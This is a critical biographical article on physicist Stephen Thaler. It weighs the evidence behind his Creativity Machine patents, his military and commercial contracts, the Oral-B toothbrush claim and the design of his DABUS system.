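# Stephen Thaler: physicist, founder of Imagination Engines and creator of DABUS

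## From physics to the Creativity Machine, 1973 to 1997

Stephen Thaler is an American physicist who left the aerospace firm McDonnell Douglas in 1995 to build neural networks that generate new designs in response to small random changes in their connections. He is best known for asking patent and copyright offices in several countries to name his system DABUS as an inventor and an author.

Thaler grew up in St. Louis and graduated summa cum laude from Westminster College in Missouri. He studied chemistry, physics, mathematics and Russian there, according to *Stephen L. Thaler, Ph.D*, a biography published by his company, Imagination Engines. He then did graduate work in chemistry at UCLA. The company lists this only as "Masters work", but the St. Louis Post-Dispatch's *Computer Creativity Machine simulates the human brain* (2004) and journalist Tomas Weber's *The inventor who fell in love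 with his AI* both credit him with a master's degree.

Accounts of his doctorate from the University of Missouri-Columbia also differ. The two press profiles say it was in nuclear physics, while the company says only physics. The thesis topic favours the company's version. AIPLA's *Stephen Thaler*, a speaker's biography from an association of intellectual-property lawyers, describes research on radiation damage in silicon, which is a solid-state problem, and Imagination Engines' *IEI History* says he was studying solid-state theory in 1976. Both sources are biographical notes, not university records. For the thesis, he simulated the damage on computer lattices, grids of points in which each point affects its neighbours. According to the company timeline, he liked to "heat" such grids until the patterns stored in them dissolved, and the dissolving patterns sometimes suggested ideas to him.

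Thaler worked as a production chemist at Mallinckrodt Nuclear in 1973–74 and as a technical specialist at McDonnell Douglas from 1981 to 1995. At McDonnell Douglas he used high-energy lasers to grow diamond and neural networks to find the process settings for growing it. His company says that in 1986 he invented the world's fastest diamond deposition technique. Patent Leaderboard's *Stephen L. Thaler* lists 16 US patents in his name and credits four to Boeing, which merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Four of the 16 concern coatings, including a diamond-like coating (1991) and a laser deposition process (1996). The coating patents' titles confirm this line of work but not the speed claim, and none mentions a neural network.

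A neural network is a program made of simple linked units. Each unit adds up the signals that reach it and sends a signal onward if the total is high enough. Each link has a number, called the connection weight, that multiplies any signal passing along it. A positive weight excites the next unit, and a negative weight suppresses it. To train the network, a programmer feeds in examples and compares the output with the right answer. A procedure called back-propagation then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many rounds, the weights capture patterns in the examples that nobody has written down as rules.

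*Death of a Gedanken Creature* (Thaler, 1995) describes an imaginary animal with two sense cells, each sending 0 or 1. The cells send the same value for food (0,0 or 1,1) and different values for predators (1,0 or 0,1). Each cell connects to a hidden unit and an output unit with weights of +1, and the hidden unit connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. The hidden unit fires if its total input exceeds 1.5. The output unit fires if its total input exceeds 0.5, and the animal then flees. When the cells send 1,1 for food, the hidden unit receives 2 and fires, so the output unit receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and the animal approaches. When they send 1,0 for a predator, the hidden unit receives only 1 and does not fire, so the output unit receives 1 and the animal flees.

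### Damaging a trained network

In the evenings, outside his diamond work, Thaler began to damage networks on purpose. The St. Louis Post-Dispatch connects this with near-death experiences, then a popular subject on television, which led him to wonder what would happen if he "killed" a network. He wrote a program he called the Grim Reaper to cut a network's connections, and on Christmas Eve he used it on a network he had trained on the words of Christmas carols. His company and Weber date this to 1988, the newspaper to 1989. After losing its first few connections, the network still produced whole carols. As the damage grew, it mixed fragments of them into new lines, the last of which was about all men going "to good earth" in an eternal silent night. According to Weber, Thaler had expected misspellings and jumbled text because the network handled text one character at a time.

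This story rests on Thaler's recollection. He picked one striking line from an unknown amount of output, so it cannot show how often a damaged network writes sense. The company's dates also conflict, as a separate Imagination Engines page puts the founding discovery in 1975. The published record starts in 1993, with a conference paper by Thaler and an item by Philip Yam in *Scientific American*. According to the company, Yam at first thought the work resembled that of Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut, who were damaging small networks to imitate dyslexia. Damaging networks was therefore not new, but Thaler's variation was to withhold any meaningful input while he did it.

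The imaginary animal shows why damage should bring out memories and not just noise. Suppose that food of type 1,1 is present and the −2 link fails. The output unit now receives 2, and the animal flees from the food, which is the wrong response but one the network already had. In larger networks, the intact layers beyond a break similarly receive an altered pattern of signals and convert it into something close to what they learned in training. Thaler calls this the "virtual input effect" because the output changes as if the input had changed.

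His fullest early account appeared in the journal *Neural Networks* in January 1995. Imagination Engines' *Virtual Input Phenomena* describes the experiment. Thaler trained a network to turn three whole numbers into a figure with fourfold symmetry, fixed the input at (0, 0, 0), and removed between 0 and 30% of the weights at random. Even with zero input, the hidden units received constant signals, called biases, and he was cutting those connections too, so the activity inside the network kept changing. In the sequence the company shows, the output was mostly one learned figure after another until 20% of the weights were gone. Then a less symmetric figure appeared that was not in the training set.

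For the near-death journal, Thaler ran a larger test on a more "evolved" animal with six processing units and 15 weights. He set both sense cells to ½, so that they indicated neither food nor predator, and simulated 10,000 deaths by random cutting. The outputs clustered at 0 (food) and 1 (predator), with further peaks at 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73. Thaler interprets the middle peak as either "nothing" or an equal blend of food and predator, and the outer two as dangerous food and a slow, edible predator. He grants that these are human interpretations. Networks trained by back-propagation commonly use a logistic output unit, which gives 0.50 when its summed input is zero and 0.27 or 0.73 when the sum is −1 or +1. If Thaler's did, the middle peak may simply come from an output unit cut off from the rest of the network.

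Thaler argues that a dying human brain would likewise replay stored impressions and then blend them, which could account for the life review and the visions in near-death reports without anything supernatural. His simulations show that a network with no informative input can produce learned patterns, and then variants of them, as it loses connections, but they offer only an analogy for brains. Thaler provides no recordings from dying brains and no comparison between network outputs and patients' reports. He also argues that if the visions had a supernatural source, survivors should describe two separate layers of experience, one neurological and one otherworldly, and they do not. This assumes that brain damage produces the neurological layer, which is the point at issue. Thaler later speculated in *The Death Dream and Near-Death Darwinism* that the same simulations could be the basis for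 a model of salvation and damnation.

### How the Creativity Machine works

Thaler's more modest engineering idea was that if lightly damaging a neural network yields plausible new patterns, a second program could identify the useful ones. He named the combination the Creativity Machine and described it in his first neural-network patent, *Device for the autonomous generation of useful information* (Thaler, 1997), and in a 1996 article for the magazine *PC AI* that Imagination Engines has republished.

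A network is first trained in the ordinary way on examples from some field, such as tunes, car specifications or chemical formulas. The program then disturbs the network without permanently cutting connections. It makes small, usually random changes to the weights or feeds random numbers to the inputs. Thaler calls a network in this state an imagination engine. His patent describes one trained on pictures of animals, which produces intact cows and birds at low disturbance and a flying cow at higher disturbance. In the magazine article, he notes that too much disturbance produces nonsense. A separately trained critic network scores each output, and the program stores those that pass a threshold. The critic's scores can also feed back to the imagination engine. In current versions, according to Imagination Engines, the critic can raise the noise to get more novelty or lower it so that the engine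 can learn a promising pattern.

The following numbers are an illustration, not Thaler's. A tiny network stores two mugs, each described by its width in centimetres at top, middle and base. Input 0 stands for a straight mug (8, 8, 8) and input 1 for a waisted mug (8, 4, 8). Top and base are always 8, and

middle width = 8 − 4 × w × input,

where w is a connection weight that training has set to 1. Now hold the input at 1 and change only w.

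| Weight w | Widths | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 4, 8 | The waisted mug, as trained |
| 0 (link cut) | 8, 8, 8 | The straight mug, although the input still calls for the waisted one |
| 0.5 | 8, 6, 8 | A new mug, between the two stored ones |
| 2.5 | 8, −2, 8 | An impossible object |

A critic trained on people's ratings of mugs might accept the third row and reject the last. The arithmetic does not separate the good variant from the impossible one, so the result depends heavily on the critic and on how much noise the operator allows.

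Thaler's patent *Device for the autonomous generation of useful information*, available on Google Patents, describes a music machine whose imagination engine was trained on "Twinkle, Twinkle Little Star", "Daisy" and "Mary Had a Little Lamb". To train the critic, Thaler had people rate short computer-made note sequences from 0 to 10, then added real melodies scored 10 and random noise scored 0. The machine kept themes that the critic rated above 8. No person intervened while it ran, but the critic's ratings were based on an average of human opinions gathered beforehand.

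The car designer in the same patent used a stricter kind of critic. Its imagination engine turned 29 performance figures into 29 design specifications, and the critic predicted performance from those specifications. If about ten attempts failed to meet the target, the program began removing weights from the engine one at a time, and put back any whose removal pushed the predicted performance out of range. One run produced a design that the critic predicted would get at least 30 miles per gallon on the highway and have a price of at most $25,000, though no physical car was built to test those predictions.

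Thaler's strongest early test was in chemistry. According to the *PC AI* article, he trained an imagination engine on about 200 correct formulas, such as water and iron oxide, and a critic on 200 compounds with published hardness values. With noise applied, the machine proposed two-element compounds and ranked them by predicted hardness. Cubic boron nitride and boron carbide were near the top. Both are known ultrahard materials, and Thaler says neither was in the training data of either network. The list also included a form of carbon nitride that others had already conjectured, and some untested polymers of carbon, boron and beryllium. The next year he published a version of the work in a metallurgical journal as *Autonomous Ultrahard Materials Discovery via Spreadsheet-Implemented Neural Network Cascades* (Thaler, 1997).

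Recovering known answers is a fair check on the critic but weaker evidence that an imagination engine is needed. By Thaler's count, about 100 elements give only 10,000 simple pairings, few enough for a computer of the time to list and score without noise, and he concedes that the advantage "may not at first seem significant" for compounds this simple. He expected it to matter for hydrocarbons, where there are far too many possibilities to list. That December, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996), later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, asked on a mailing list whether the machine was creative or relied on brute force like the chess computer Deep Blue. Thaler's answer in *PC AI* was that the engine's surviving weights rule out most absurd candidates before the critic evaluates them. That argument is reasonable, and comparing the number of candidates tried with and without the engine would have tested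 it.

*New Scientist* had carried a cover story on the machine by Bob Holmes in January 1996. According to the article, as quoted to the same list by Damien Broderick (1996), Thaler was reluctant to discuss the exact configuration of the materials machine because he had applied for a patent, which made it hard for others to repeat the work. The article closed with a sceptic from the AI field who, in the company's retelling, compared the Creativity Machine to a perpetual motion machine, presumably meaning that noise cannot create knowledge. Imagination Engines replied that the machine runs on entropy, which is plentiful, but this does not answer the objection. A better reply is that the knowledge comes from the training examples and the critic's ratings, and noise only moves the search along. However, that makes the machine sound much less autonomous than it does in Thaler's descriptions.

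### The patents and the dispute over GANs

Thaler filed the first of his three main early patents, US 5,659,666, in October 1994, and the patent office granted it on 19 August 1997. Claim 1 covers a trained network under steadily increasing perturbation, a critic network trained to pick out desirable outputs, and feedback between them. Claim 2 is broader in one respect because it requires only noise on the inputs and some "means for monitoring" the outputs, which can be an ordinary program routine. As background, Thaler wrote that people had previously used neural networks for non-creative tasks such as pattern recognition. This was too broad, because computer-graphics researchers had described a neural-network method for creating new patterns from examples by 1991.

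US 5,845,271 covers a way to build and train neural networks inside a spreadsheet without separate algorithmic software. In the abstract, reproduced in Imagination Engines' *IEI Patents*, Thaler describes networks that can train themselves in the spreadsheet and connect into larger systems. This work is the basis of his Self-Training Artificial Neural Network Object (STANNO), and he has credited the invention to the Creativity Machine. The company's patent list gives the grant date as 22 December 1998, but its timeline and Patent Leaderboard both give 1 December.

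Thaler (2008) revised the Creativity Machine in US 7,454,388, *Device for the autonomous bootstrapping of useful information*, to fix what he now called a weakness, the earlier design's inability to learn from its own successes and failures. In the new design, both networks keep learning while the system runs. The system tries a pattern and measures the effect. If the effect is good, the imagination engine trains on that pattern as a new memory, while the critic learns to associate the pattern with its result. In one example, a police sketch program, a victim rates random faces for likeness to the attacker, the critic learns to predict the ratings, and the engine trains on the better faces until its dominant memory resembles the attacker.

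Thaler told Weber that he suspects generative adversarial networks (GANs) of infringing his Creativity Machine patent. Ian Goodfellow devised GANs, an influential method of image generation, in 2014. Thaler associates them with Google, which declined to comment. Goodfellow did not answer Weber's emails. Imagination Engines also maintains that the 2008 patent "elegantly solved" the problem of telling real from fake.

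The two designs do look alike on a block diagram, with one network generating and another judging. They differ in how they learn. In a GAN, as Goodfellow explains in Bauman (2025), in *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*, the judging network (the discriminator) receives a mixture of real images and images from the generator, and estimates the probability that each is real. The networks then pull in opposite directions on a single quantity, in standard notation

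E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where x is a real image, z a set of random numbers, G(z) the image that the generator makes from them, D the discriminator's estimate that an image is real, and E an average over many cases. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this quantity and the generator to lower it. The generator's correction comes from tracing the error back through the discriminator, weight by weight. In theory the contest ends when the generated images are so good that the discriminator can only guess.

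The machine in the 1997 patent has no such contest. Thaler trained both networks beforehand, and the critic's feedback changes the noise or removes weights but does not train the engine to make better patterns. The patent comes closest to a GAN in a second music example, where the critic's training set combined popular themes scored 1, random noise scored 0 and about 100 tunes from a similar imagination engine. But a human panel scored those tunes on merit, and this training happened once, whereas a GAN's discriminator treats every generated image as fake and keeps retraining as the fakes improve.

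The 2008 patent comes closer because both networks learn together, but they cooperate. The critic learns to predict value, and the engine learns by rehearsing patterns that worked, without corrections passed back through the critic. The company's remark about real and fake probably refers to what Thaler calls a group membership filter, a network trained to reproduce examples of one kind, such as faces. It reproduces a new face accurately and a foot badly, so the size of the error shows whether an image belongs. Thaler includes this filter in claim 53, but it learns only from genuine examples, and no generator is trained to defeat it.

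Their aims also differ. Thaler perturbs a network to push it beyond its examples, while Goodfellow told Bauman that a GAN should stay within the range of its examples, and that GANs therefore have "imagination but not creativity". The evidence supports a claim that Thaler paired a generating network with a judging one some twenty years before GANs, but not that he invented adversarial training. His first patent would in any case have run out in October 2014, within five months of Goodfellow's first working GAN. Thaler's 2008 design may be closer to the later image generators that companies tune on users' ratings, which Goodfellow finds harder to call uncreative. In those generators, as in the police sketch program, people score what the machine produces and the machine learns to produce more of what they like.

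## The work of Imagination Engines for government and industry

Thaler traded as Dendrite Neurocomputing from 1995 until August 1997, when he incorporated the business in Missouri as Imagination Engines. The company's income came from research contracts and licences, and most of what it has disclosed came from the US Air Force.

Imagination Engines also tried to build other businesses around the patents. The company says that in 2003 it spun off Synaptrix Financial Prediction, to forecast share prices minute by minute, and Synaptrix Parts Inspection, to check car parts by camera. The name Synaptrix came from a Creativity Machine that Thaler had trained on English words. A renewable-energy company took a licence in 2004. In 2008 Thaler set up a Michigan company, Imagitron, and the state's Senate passed a resolution honouring him for it. Imagination Engines' timeline gives the value of six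 government awards but no sales figures for any of these ventures.

| Date | Payer | Work | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | Air Force | Robots for buried targets | $750,000 |
| May 2004 | Transportation Security Administration | Airport security, jointly with Montana Tech | $800,000 |
| April 2005 | NASA | Control system for an omnidirectional robot | $80,000 |
| May 2005 | Air Force | Terrain-sensing robots, first phase | $100,000 |
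| May 2006 | Air Force | Terrain-sensing robots, second phase | $750,000 |
| July 2006 | Air Force | Addition to the 2004 robot contract | $180,000 |

Excluding the airport contract, which the company shared, the awards total $1.86 million. The last of the large ones ran until about mid-2008, so the average was a little over $400,000 a year before wages and equipment, enough for a very small firm. For at least part of the company's early years, Thaler also worked as principal scientist at the firm Sytex. Years later he told Weber that his AIs did not bring in enough money to keep him and his wife in middle-class comfort.

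### The warhead design program

In August 1999 the company sold Eglin Air Force Base in Florida a site licence for a Creativity Machine that helped design warheads. The St. Louis Post-Dispatch called this Thaler's first Air Force contract, although the company says an Air Force materials project had begun eighteen months earlier. The warhead program is the best documented of his contracts because Thaler described it and cited the contract number in *The Warhead Design Creativity Machine* (2001), written for the newsletter of a Defense Department information centre.

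A designer in this field starts with a desired effect and must find a design that produces it. Thaler explains that one network cannot simply be trained to work backwards from effect to design, because several designs may have the same effect. A network that can give only one answer tends to give an average of them, which may not work at all. Feeding random designs to a network that predicts effects is no better, because most random designs are physically impossible.

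He therefore used two networks. He trained the first, the imagination engine, to reproduce known designs, so that its weights captured how the features of a workable design vary together. When the program slightly disturbed some of those weights, a change in one feature tended to bring suitable changes in the others. He trained the second, the critic, on field-test measurements, and it predicted the effect of each variant. The search ended when a prediction came close enough to the target.

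Thaler had only seven designs to work with, all unclassified. The critic's root-mean-square error, an average that gives extra weight to large misses, was about 5% on the training data and about 8% on designs he held out of training. He attributes the 5% to errors in the original measurements. He expected the critic to do worse on designs far from its examples, so he ran the machine at low perturbation and got designs that differed only slightly from the known ones.

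The 8% error is reasonable evidence that the critic could predict the behaviour of a design similar to those it had learned from. But seven designs are very few, however many measurements each one supplies, and another seven might have given a quite different error. It also doesn't measure how well the imagination engine worked. With the same critic, a program that blended known designs might have found equally good variants, and so might a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines candidate solutions and keeps the best. Thaler dismisses genetic algorithms as "hit and miss", but he reports no trial against one. He also doesn't report that anyone built a design the machine proposed, and he describes that stage as still to come. The work supports his description of it as a proof of principle.

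### The Oral-B CrossAction toothbrush

Imagination Engines says its first contract was to design a toothbrush for "a major personal hygiene company". The St. Louis Post-Dispatch reported in 2004 that Thaler had "technically" invented the Oral-B CrossAction, after a Creativity Machine generated the idea of crossing the bristles. Thaler later showed Weber a contract from Gillette, which owned Oral-B. The contract is good evidence that Gillette hired him, but it doesn't show what Gillette did with the results. Neither Weber nor Imagination Engines mentions a fee.

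Gillette's patents make the claim about crossed bristles hard to accept. *Toothbrush with rectangular bristles* (Bredall, Breuer and colleagues, 1995), a Gillette patent granted in March 1995, had already described a brush with bristles pointing in at least two directions. A later Gillette patent, *Toothbrush* (Beals, Wong-Paredes and colleagues, 2001), describes two outer rows of tufts leaning away from the handle and an inner row leaning towards it. It lists five inventors, all human, and Gillette first applied for it in November 1997, three months after Thaler incorporated his company. In the background section, the inventors acknowledge that earlier brushes had tufts leaning both ways, but object that those tufts were all much the same length and shape. They largely claim variation in the tufts as new.

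The patent does not use the CrossAction name, but its bristle arrangement matches the "bristles angled in opposing directions" that Dental Economics' *New angle on oral health* (1999) announced that April. Maisie Wong-Paredes, one of the inventors, showed a reporter around Oral-B's laboratory for Salon's *Deep, active penetration* (2000). Salon reported that the brush took three years and $72 million to develop. The team had filmed people brushing at home, sorted their grips into five types and shaped the handle to suit them.

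*The Oral-B CrossAction Manual Toothbrush* (Cugini and Warren, 2006), a review whose second author worked for Gillette, reports that the angle of the bristles came from robotic brushing tests. Researchers saw that bristles reach furthest between the teeth when the brush changes direction, and guessed that bristles already leaning in the direction of travel would do better. Tilts of up to 12 degrees from vertical made little difference. Beyond that, the bristles went in deeper and more often, and the team settled on 16 degrees. In a robotic comparison with an otherwise identical brush with upright bristles, the tilted one penetrated 9.6% better and cleaned 15.5% better per stroke.

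Neither Salon nor Cugini and Warren mention a neural network. Thaler's machine may still have helped with tuft lengths or some other detail, since a manufacturer has little reason to advertise a consultant's part in its product. But the one idea the newspaper credits to the machine was not new, and Gillette's researchers had a physical reason for the angle they chose. The evidence supports "worked on the CrossAction for Gillette" much better than "invented" it.

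### Half a million possible materials

In February 1998 Imagination Engines won a first-phase award from Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), a US programme that funds small firms in stages, for work with the Air Force laboratory at Wright-Patterson in Ohio. Under this materials contract, the company continued the chemistry work that Thaler had described in *PC AI*. The company does not state the sum, but first-phase awards now usually pay between $50,000 and $250,000, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Latest Small Business Tech Contracts Include Airborne AI, VR Training*.

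After nine months of gathering data, the company ran a Creativity Machine that listed about half a million possible compounds and material systems with their predicted properties. Imagination Engines says these include "thousands of new materials discoveries," among them candidates for high-temperature superconductors and materials harder than diamond. By 2004 the Post-Dispatch was crediting Thaler with discovering substances harder than diamond.

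Thaler's 1998 paper in the *Journal of Alloys and Compounds*, which Imagination Engines lists as *Predicting ultra-hard binary compounds via cascaded auto- and hetero-associative neural networks*, is more restrained. An auto-associative network learns to reproduce its input, so it can serve as the source of new formulas. A hetero-associative network turns one kind of information into another, here a formula into a hardness value. Binary compounds contain two elements, so this was again the simple case in which a computer could list every pairing.

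The paper's acceptance by a materials journal gives the method some standing among specialists, but a predicted compound is not a discovery until a laboratory has made it, checked its structure and measured it. The company's timeline lists many talks and much press coverage but no such result. A list of half a million candidates is also of limited use to a chemist who does not know how often its predictions are wrong. The best evidence for the materials work is still the early run in which the machine ranked two known ultrahard materials near the top.

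### Robots that learned to walk

The robot work began with an Air Force request for proposals, which the Defense Department listed as topic AF03-148, "Creative Robots to Defeat Deeply Buried Targets". Imagination Engines won a nine-month feasibility study in April 2003 and the $750,000 second phase in March 2004. The munitions laboratory at Eglin ran the project. It was already a customer of Thaler's, which may explain the word "creative" in the official title.

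The aim, as Hambling (2006) describes it in *Attack Of The Genius Robot Cockroach Swarm*, was for a group of robots to enter an underground facility, explore it together and recognise their target, all without radio contact. Most of his account comes from an interview with Thaler.

The demonstrations were on a much smaller scale. The Post-Dispatch's reporter saw H3, a black plastic robot with six legs and no programmed gait, learn to move toward a sonar beacon. Its legs flailed at first, but the program learned which movements happened to bring the robot closer to the beacon, and within seconds the robot had combined enough of them to scuttle forward. Hambling describes a video in which a six-legged robot took eight minutes to learn to walk. In April 2004, according to Imagination Engines, a robot with 18 controllable leg movements taught itself to go forwards and backwards, turn and shuffle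 sideways, and then used sonar to find its way around buildings. Another used a camera to pick out a toy missile launcher and chose a path around gravel on which its feet would slip.

In 2003 the company showed a simulated swarm of robots that pooled their sonar readings to draw the floor plan of a randomly generated building, while keeping their routes from overlapping too much. Weber later visited the workshop where Thaler had built his prototypes and thought it looked like "a low-budget, one-man robot laboratory", with toy jets and tanks scattered among the cables.

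These accounts make it believable that Thaler's software could learn a gait by trial and error and steer a small robot to a goal. They contain no success rates or comparisons with other learning methods, and the test with a toy launcher on a gravel bed was far simpler than the conditions at a defended bunker.

The payments are better documented than the technology's performance. *Advanced Algorithms to Enhance Mobile Autonomous Robots* (Rich, 2009), an article published by the Air Force, confirms a second-phase contract for terrain-sensing robots that matches the company's 2006 award. The three largest robot payments and the $100,000 study add up to $1.78 million, and the 2003 feasibility study would bring the total close to the $2 million that Weber reports. Second-phase SBIR awards are usually $750,000 over two years, so the sums do not suggest that the Air Force singled the company out.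 A second such award does suggest that the laboratory was content with the first. The company lists no award for its robots from SBIR's third phase, which is meant to bring funded research into use.

### The NASA docking test

In April 2005, NASA awarded Imagination Engines an $80,000 contract for a vision-based control system for a robot that could move in any direction. The company also describes a later test at NASA's flat-floor facility in Huntsville, Alabama, where a vehicle floats on a cushion of air to imitate weightlessness. According to the company, its networks guided an 1,800-pound sled with 18 air thrusters about 50 metres towards its target, corrected its path and speed on the final approach, and docked it. The timeline has entries for this in September 2006 and March 2007, which may refer to one test or two.

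The company does not state a separate sum for the docking work, but it boasts that a laptop and a $50 webcam replaced a $10 million laser guidance system. It also contrasts its success with the failure of DART, a 2005 NASA mission in which a spacecraft was meant to approach a satellite and manoeuvre close to it automatically.

That contrast is unfair to DART, which was never meant to dock. A sled on a flat floor can slide in two directions and rotate about one axis, whereas a spacecraft can move along three axes and rotate about all three. The spacecraft also has to cope with orbital motion and with sunlight that can blind a camera or leave the target in shadow. A cheap webcam that works well enough in a test hall may be useless in orbit. The company also doesn't say how many attempts the sled made or how far off-centre it docked. Its account is specific enough about the place and equipment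 to make it credible that the test took place, but without a NASA report it remains the contractor's version. "Replaced" also seems too strong, because the timeline lists no NASA mission that later used the system.

### Intelligence work

Weber reports that Creativity Machines were part of Able Danger, a Pentagon programme that mined data before the attacks of 11 September 2001 to work out how al-Qaeda was organised. He also repeats Thaler's statement that several "three-letter agencies" had given him contracts. Weber describes no document supporting either claim, though he does describe one for Gillette.

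Slides that Imagination Engines used to seek research partners lend some support to Weber's account. They list work for US Special Operations Command on "semantic parsing", the extraction of meaning from text, both before and after the attacks. They also list a project for the Joint Warfare Analysis Center to convert neural networks into semantic networks, diagrams that link concepts in words. The slides fit Weber's account in subject and date, but they do not name Able Danger, and they are sales material. In 2004 the Post-Dispatch also credited Thaler with software that searched the internet for terrorists' messages. He probably did language work for the military in this period. The public accounts give no information about what his software contributed to Able Danger or whether analysts ever acted on its output.

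### Praise and reservations from the Air Force

Lloyd Reshard led a team at Eglin's munitions laboratory, a customer of Imagination Engines. He told the St. Louis Post-Dispatch in January 2004 that the technology had "extraordinary potential", but that anyone wanting to apply a Creativity Machine to a problem would find "no software package you can go out and buy", whereas other kinds of AI were available commercially. The Air Force was working with Thaler to fix this.

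His remark is hard to reconcile with Thaler's 2001 article on the warhead program, in which Thaler wrote that his self-training networks let staff with little knowledge of the field train and run a Creativity Machine with menus and mouse clicks. This mattered to the military because the people cleared to see secret data were seldom neural-network experts. Either the menus worked only for that program or they were not yet good enough for general use. In 2006 Hambling reported that a software toolkit for the robots would reach the military "within the next few months". The company's timeline lists faster processing the following year, but no toolkit release.

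Official enthusiasm was greatest in Rich's 2009 article. She calls the principle behind the Creativity Machine at least as important as jet propulsion or nuclear energy, and writes that it "vastly outperforms genetic algorithms running on supercomputers". She also reports that unnamed people have described it as AI's "best bet" for reaching and surpassing human intelligence.

Thaler had used the same phrase eight years earlier, when he called his method AI's "best bet" for a fully creative machine. He credited the words to a 2001 briefing by D. M. Bushnell of NASA's Langley Research Center. Thaler had given a lecture at Langley in April 1999, "Delivering What AI Originally Promised", so even the NASA endorsement may owe something to his own presentation. Other parts of Rich's article resemble language used by Thaler or his company. She writes that the networks "knit themselves" into the equivalent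 of brain pathways, and in the company's timeline networks "knitted themselves" together in both the robot and the docking projects. The contest with genetic algorithms is also an old theme of Thaler's. Only the comparison with jet propulsion and nuclear energy appears in neither his article nor the timeline.

Rich probably worked from material the company supplied, as would be natural in writing up a contractor's project. Her article is good evidence that the Air Force paid for the research, but not that the technology beat its rivals, because she cites no trial comparing them. Reshard's praise is fainter, but he was speaking for a laboratory that had been using Thaler's software for more than four years. Even then, he had nothing he could hand to a colleague.

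## DABUS: its design and the claims made for it

Thaler came to think that the Creativity Machine could never match the richness of human thought, because it had only two networks. According to Weber, he watched videos of brain scans and noticed patterns of activity that spread across regions. These patterns gave him the idea for a system with many networks, in which the amount of noise between them would determine which ones joined together. He called it DABUS, the Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience.

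He first applied for a patent on the design in January 2014. *Device and Method for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience* (Thaler, 2015) describes the mechanism in detail. The US patent office granted the patent, US 10,423,875, in September 2019. By then the title had changed to *Electro-optical device and method for identifying and inducing topological states* (Thaler, 2019), which drops the word "sentience". "Topological" here refers to the pattern of connections between networks. Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents 2023* and *Issued Patents 2024* list two successors with nearly the same title, US 11,727,251 and US 12,073,313. All three patents name Thaler as the only inventor. They show that examiners accepted the design as new, but they are not evidence that anyone tested whether it could invent or feel.

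### Networks that form chains

DABUS starts as a large collection of small, separate neural networks, which Thaler calls modules. Each one works like the group membership filter in his 2008 patent and learns to reproduce a group of related patterns, such as pictures, sounds or words. The difference between a module's input and output is the reconstruction error, δ.

To form an idea, noise or an outside signal makes one module produce a pattern. The program sends this pattern to other modules until one of them copies it with a low error. The second module then sends out its own version, a third responds, and a chain grows. The modules keep training as this happens, so the same chain forms more easily next time. Thaler suggests changing the strength of the link between two modules in proportion to

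(½ − δ₁)(½ − δ₂).

Errors of 0.1 and 0.2 give a result of 0.12, which strengthens the link, while errors of 0.1 and 0.9 give −0.16, which weakens it.

Thaler explained this to Weber using the example of wheels and axles. One module has learned from pictures of wheels and another from pictures of axles. When an axle appears, both modules recognise it because wheels and axles are both round. The two modules then join. With millions of modules, Thaler said, DABUS could learn to assemble a whole car, and with the right amount of noise it could generate ideas for new ones. He said this was only a teaching example and that DABUS had not invented any cars.

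The example shows how modules find each other, but the system cannot learn from shape alone that a wheel turns on an axle, since a dinner plate is also round. DABUS therefore needs other ways to link things. In one, a noisy module receives one pattern and produces a different one, then trains on the pair so that the first will call up the second in future. Thaler told the patent news site IPWatchdog in *AI Inventorship* (2023) that modules also bind when the system detects two or more features at the same time. A system that often detected wheels and axles on the same vehicle could link them this way.

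Such links let a chain run from an object to its effects. In Imagination Engines' toothbrush example, DABUS might join hog whiskers to a bamboo stalk, and the chain might then continue through scraping teeth and removing food to avoiding decay. By contrast, the company says that in 1996 its Creativity Machine only adjusted features of an already centuries-old product, such as the number and stiffness of the bristles. This account of the Oral-B work is more modest than the newspaper's claim that Thaler had invented the brush.

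### Hot buttons and the camera

Some modules hold memories that stand for something good or bad, and Thaler calls these hot buttons. When a chain reaches one, the program releases what he calls simulated neurotransmitters, which in software terms means it changes the amount of noise and the speed of learning. A rewarding hot button lowers the noise and speeds up learning, which strengthens the whole chain. A threatening one raises the noise, which breaks up the chain or pushes the modules into new combinations. The program can also make a module forget a pattern by training it to answer with the pattern's opposite, with every 1 changed to 0.

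Many chains form at once, and the program has to find the promising ones. To make this possible, Thaler displays the state of the modules on screens and points a camera at them. A second program, the "thalamobot", monitors the camera feed. He named it after the thalamus, a brain structure that relays signals to the cortex. The thalamobot learns what the display normally looks like and passes on only what is unusual. In one version, it divides a picture of 640 by 480 pixels into 4,800 squares, each with its own network. When Weber visited in October 2022, he saw four computer towers and a camera filming an array of screens covered in slowly moving red lines.

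The 2015 application reports an experiment with 10,000 modules, each with eight inputs, four hidden units and eight outputs. The modules learned random bytes (strings of eight ones and zeros). When Thaler fed in a byte, the screen showed each module's error as a shade of grey, and the thalamobot read the shades through the camera and converted them into an output pattern. Only 256 bytes exist, so the modules must have held many duplicates. The experiment demonstrated the link between screen and camera but did not show ideas forming. A musical example in the application comes closer to invention. Each of 10,000 modules holds a random four-note phrase. One module produces a phrase, the module with the closest memory produces a variation, and the chain often loops back to the start to make a tune.

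Imagination Engines says DABUS has no separate generator or critic, but the first claim in the 2015 application includes "at least one critic", and hot buttons do much the same job as a critic. A sceptic could ask whose tastes the hot buttons have learned, as with the Creativity Machine's critic. Thaler writes that the system of reactions "carves" itself out of the modules without deliberate engineering. But he also told IPWatchdog that people "occasionally correct system as would a parent", and those corrections could pass on the preferences of whoever makes them.

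### The food container

Thaler says that DABUS came up with two products in 2018 without being asked for either. Weber quotes the machine's output for one of them, which begins "Food drink in fractal bottle" and continues "increase surface area making faster heat transfer for warming cooling convenience pleasure".

The order of the words fits Thaler's design, with an object first, then its effects, and then things people value. "Pleasure" may well have been a hot button, although Weber does not identify it as one. The physics is also sensible, because a fractal wall has a larger surface, which lets heat pass through faster. A fractal's pattern repeats at smaller and smaller scales. If a triangular bump replaces the middle third of a straight wall, the outline becomes a third longer. Repeating this twice more on every new segment makes it about 2.4 times its original length.

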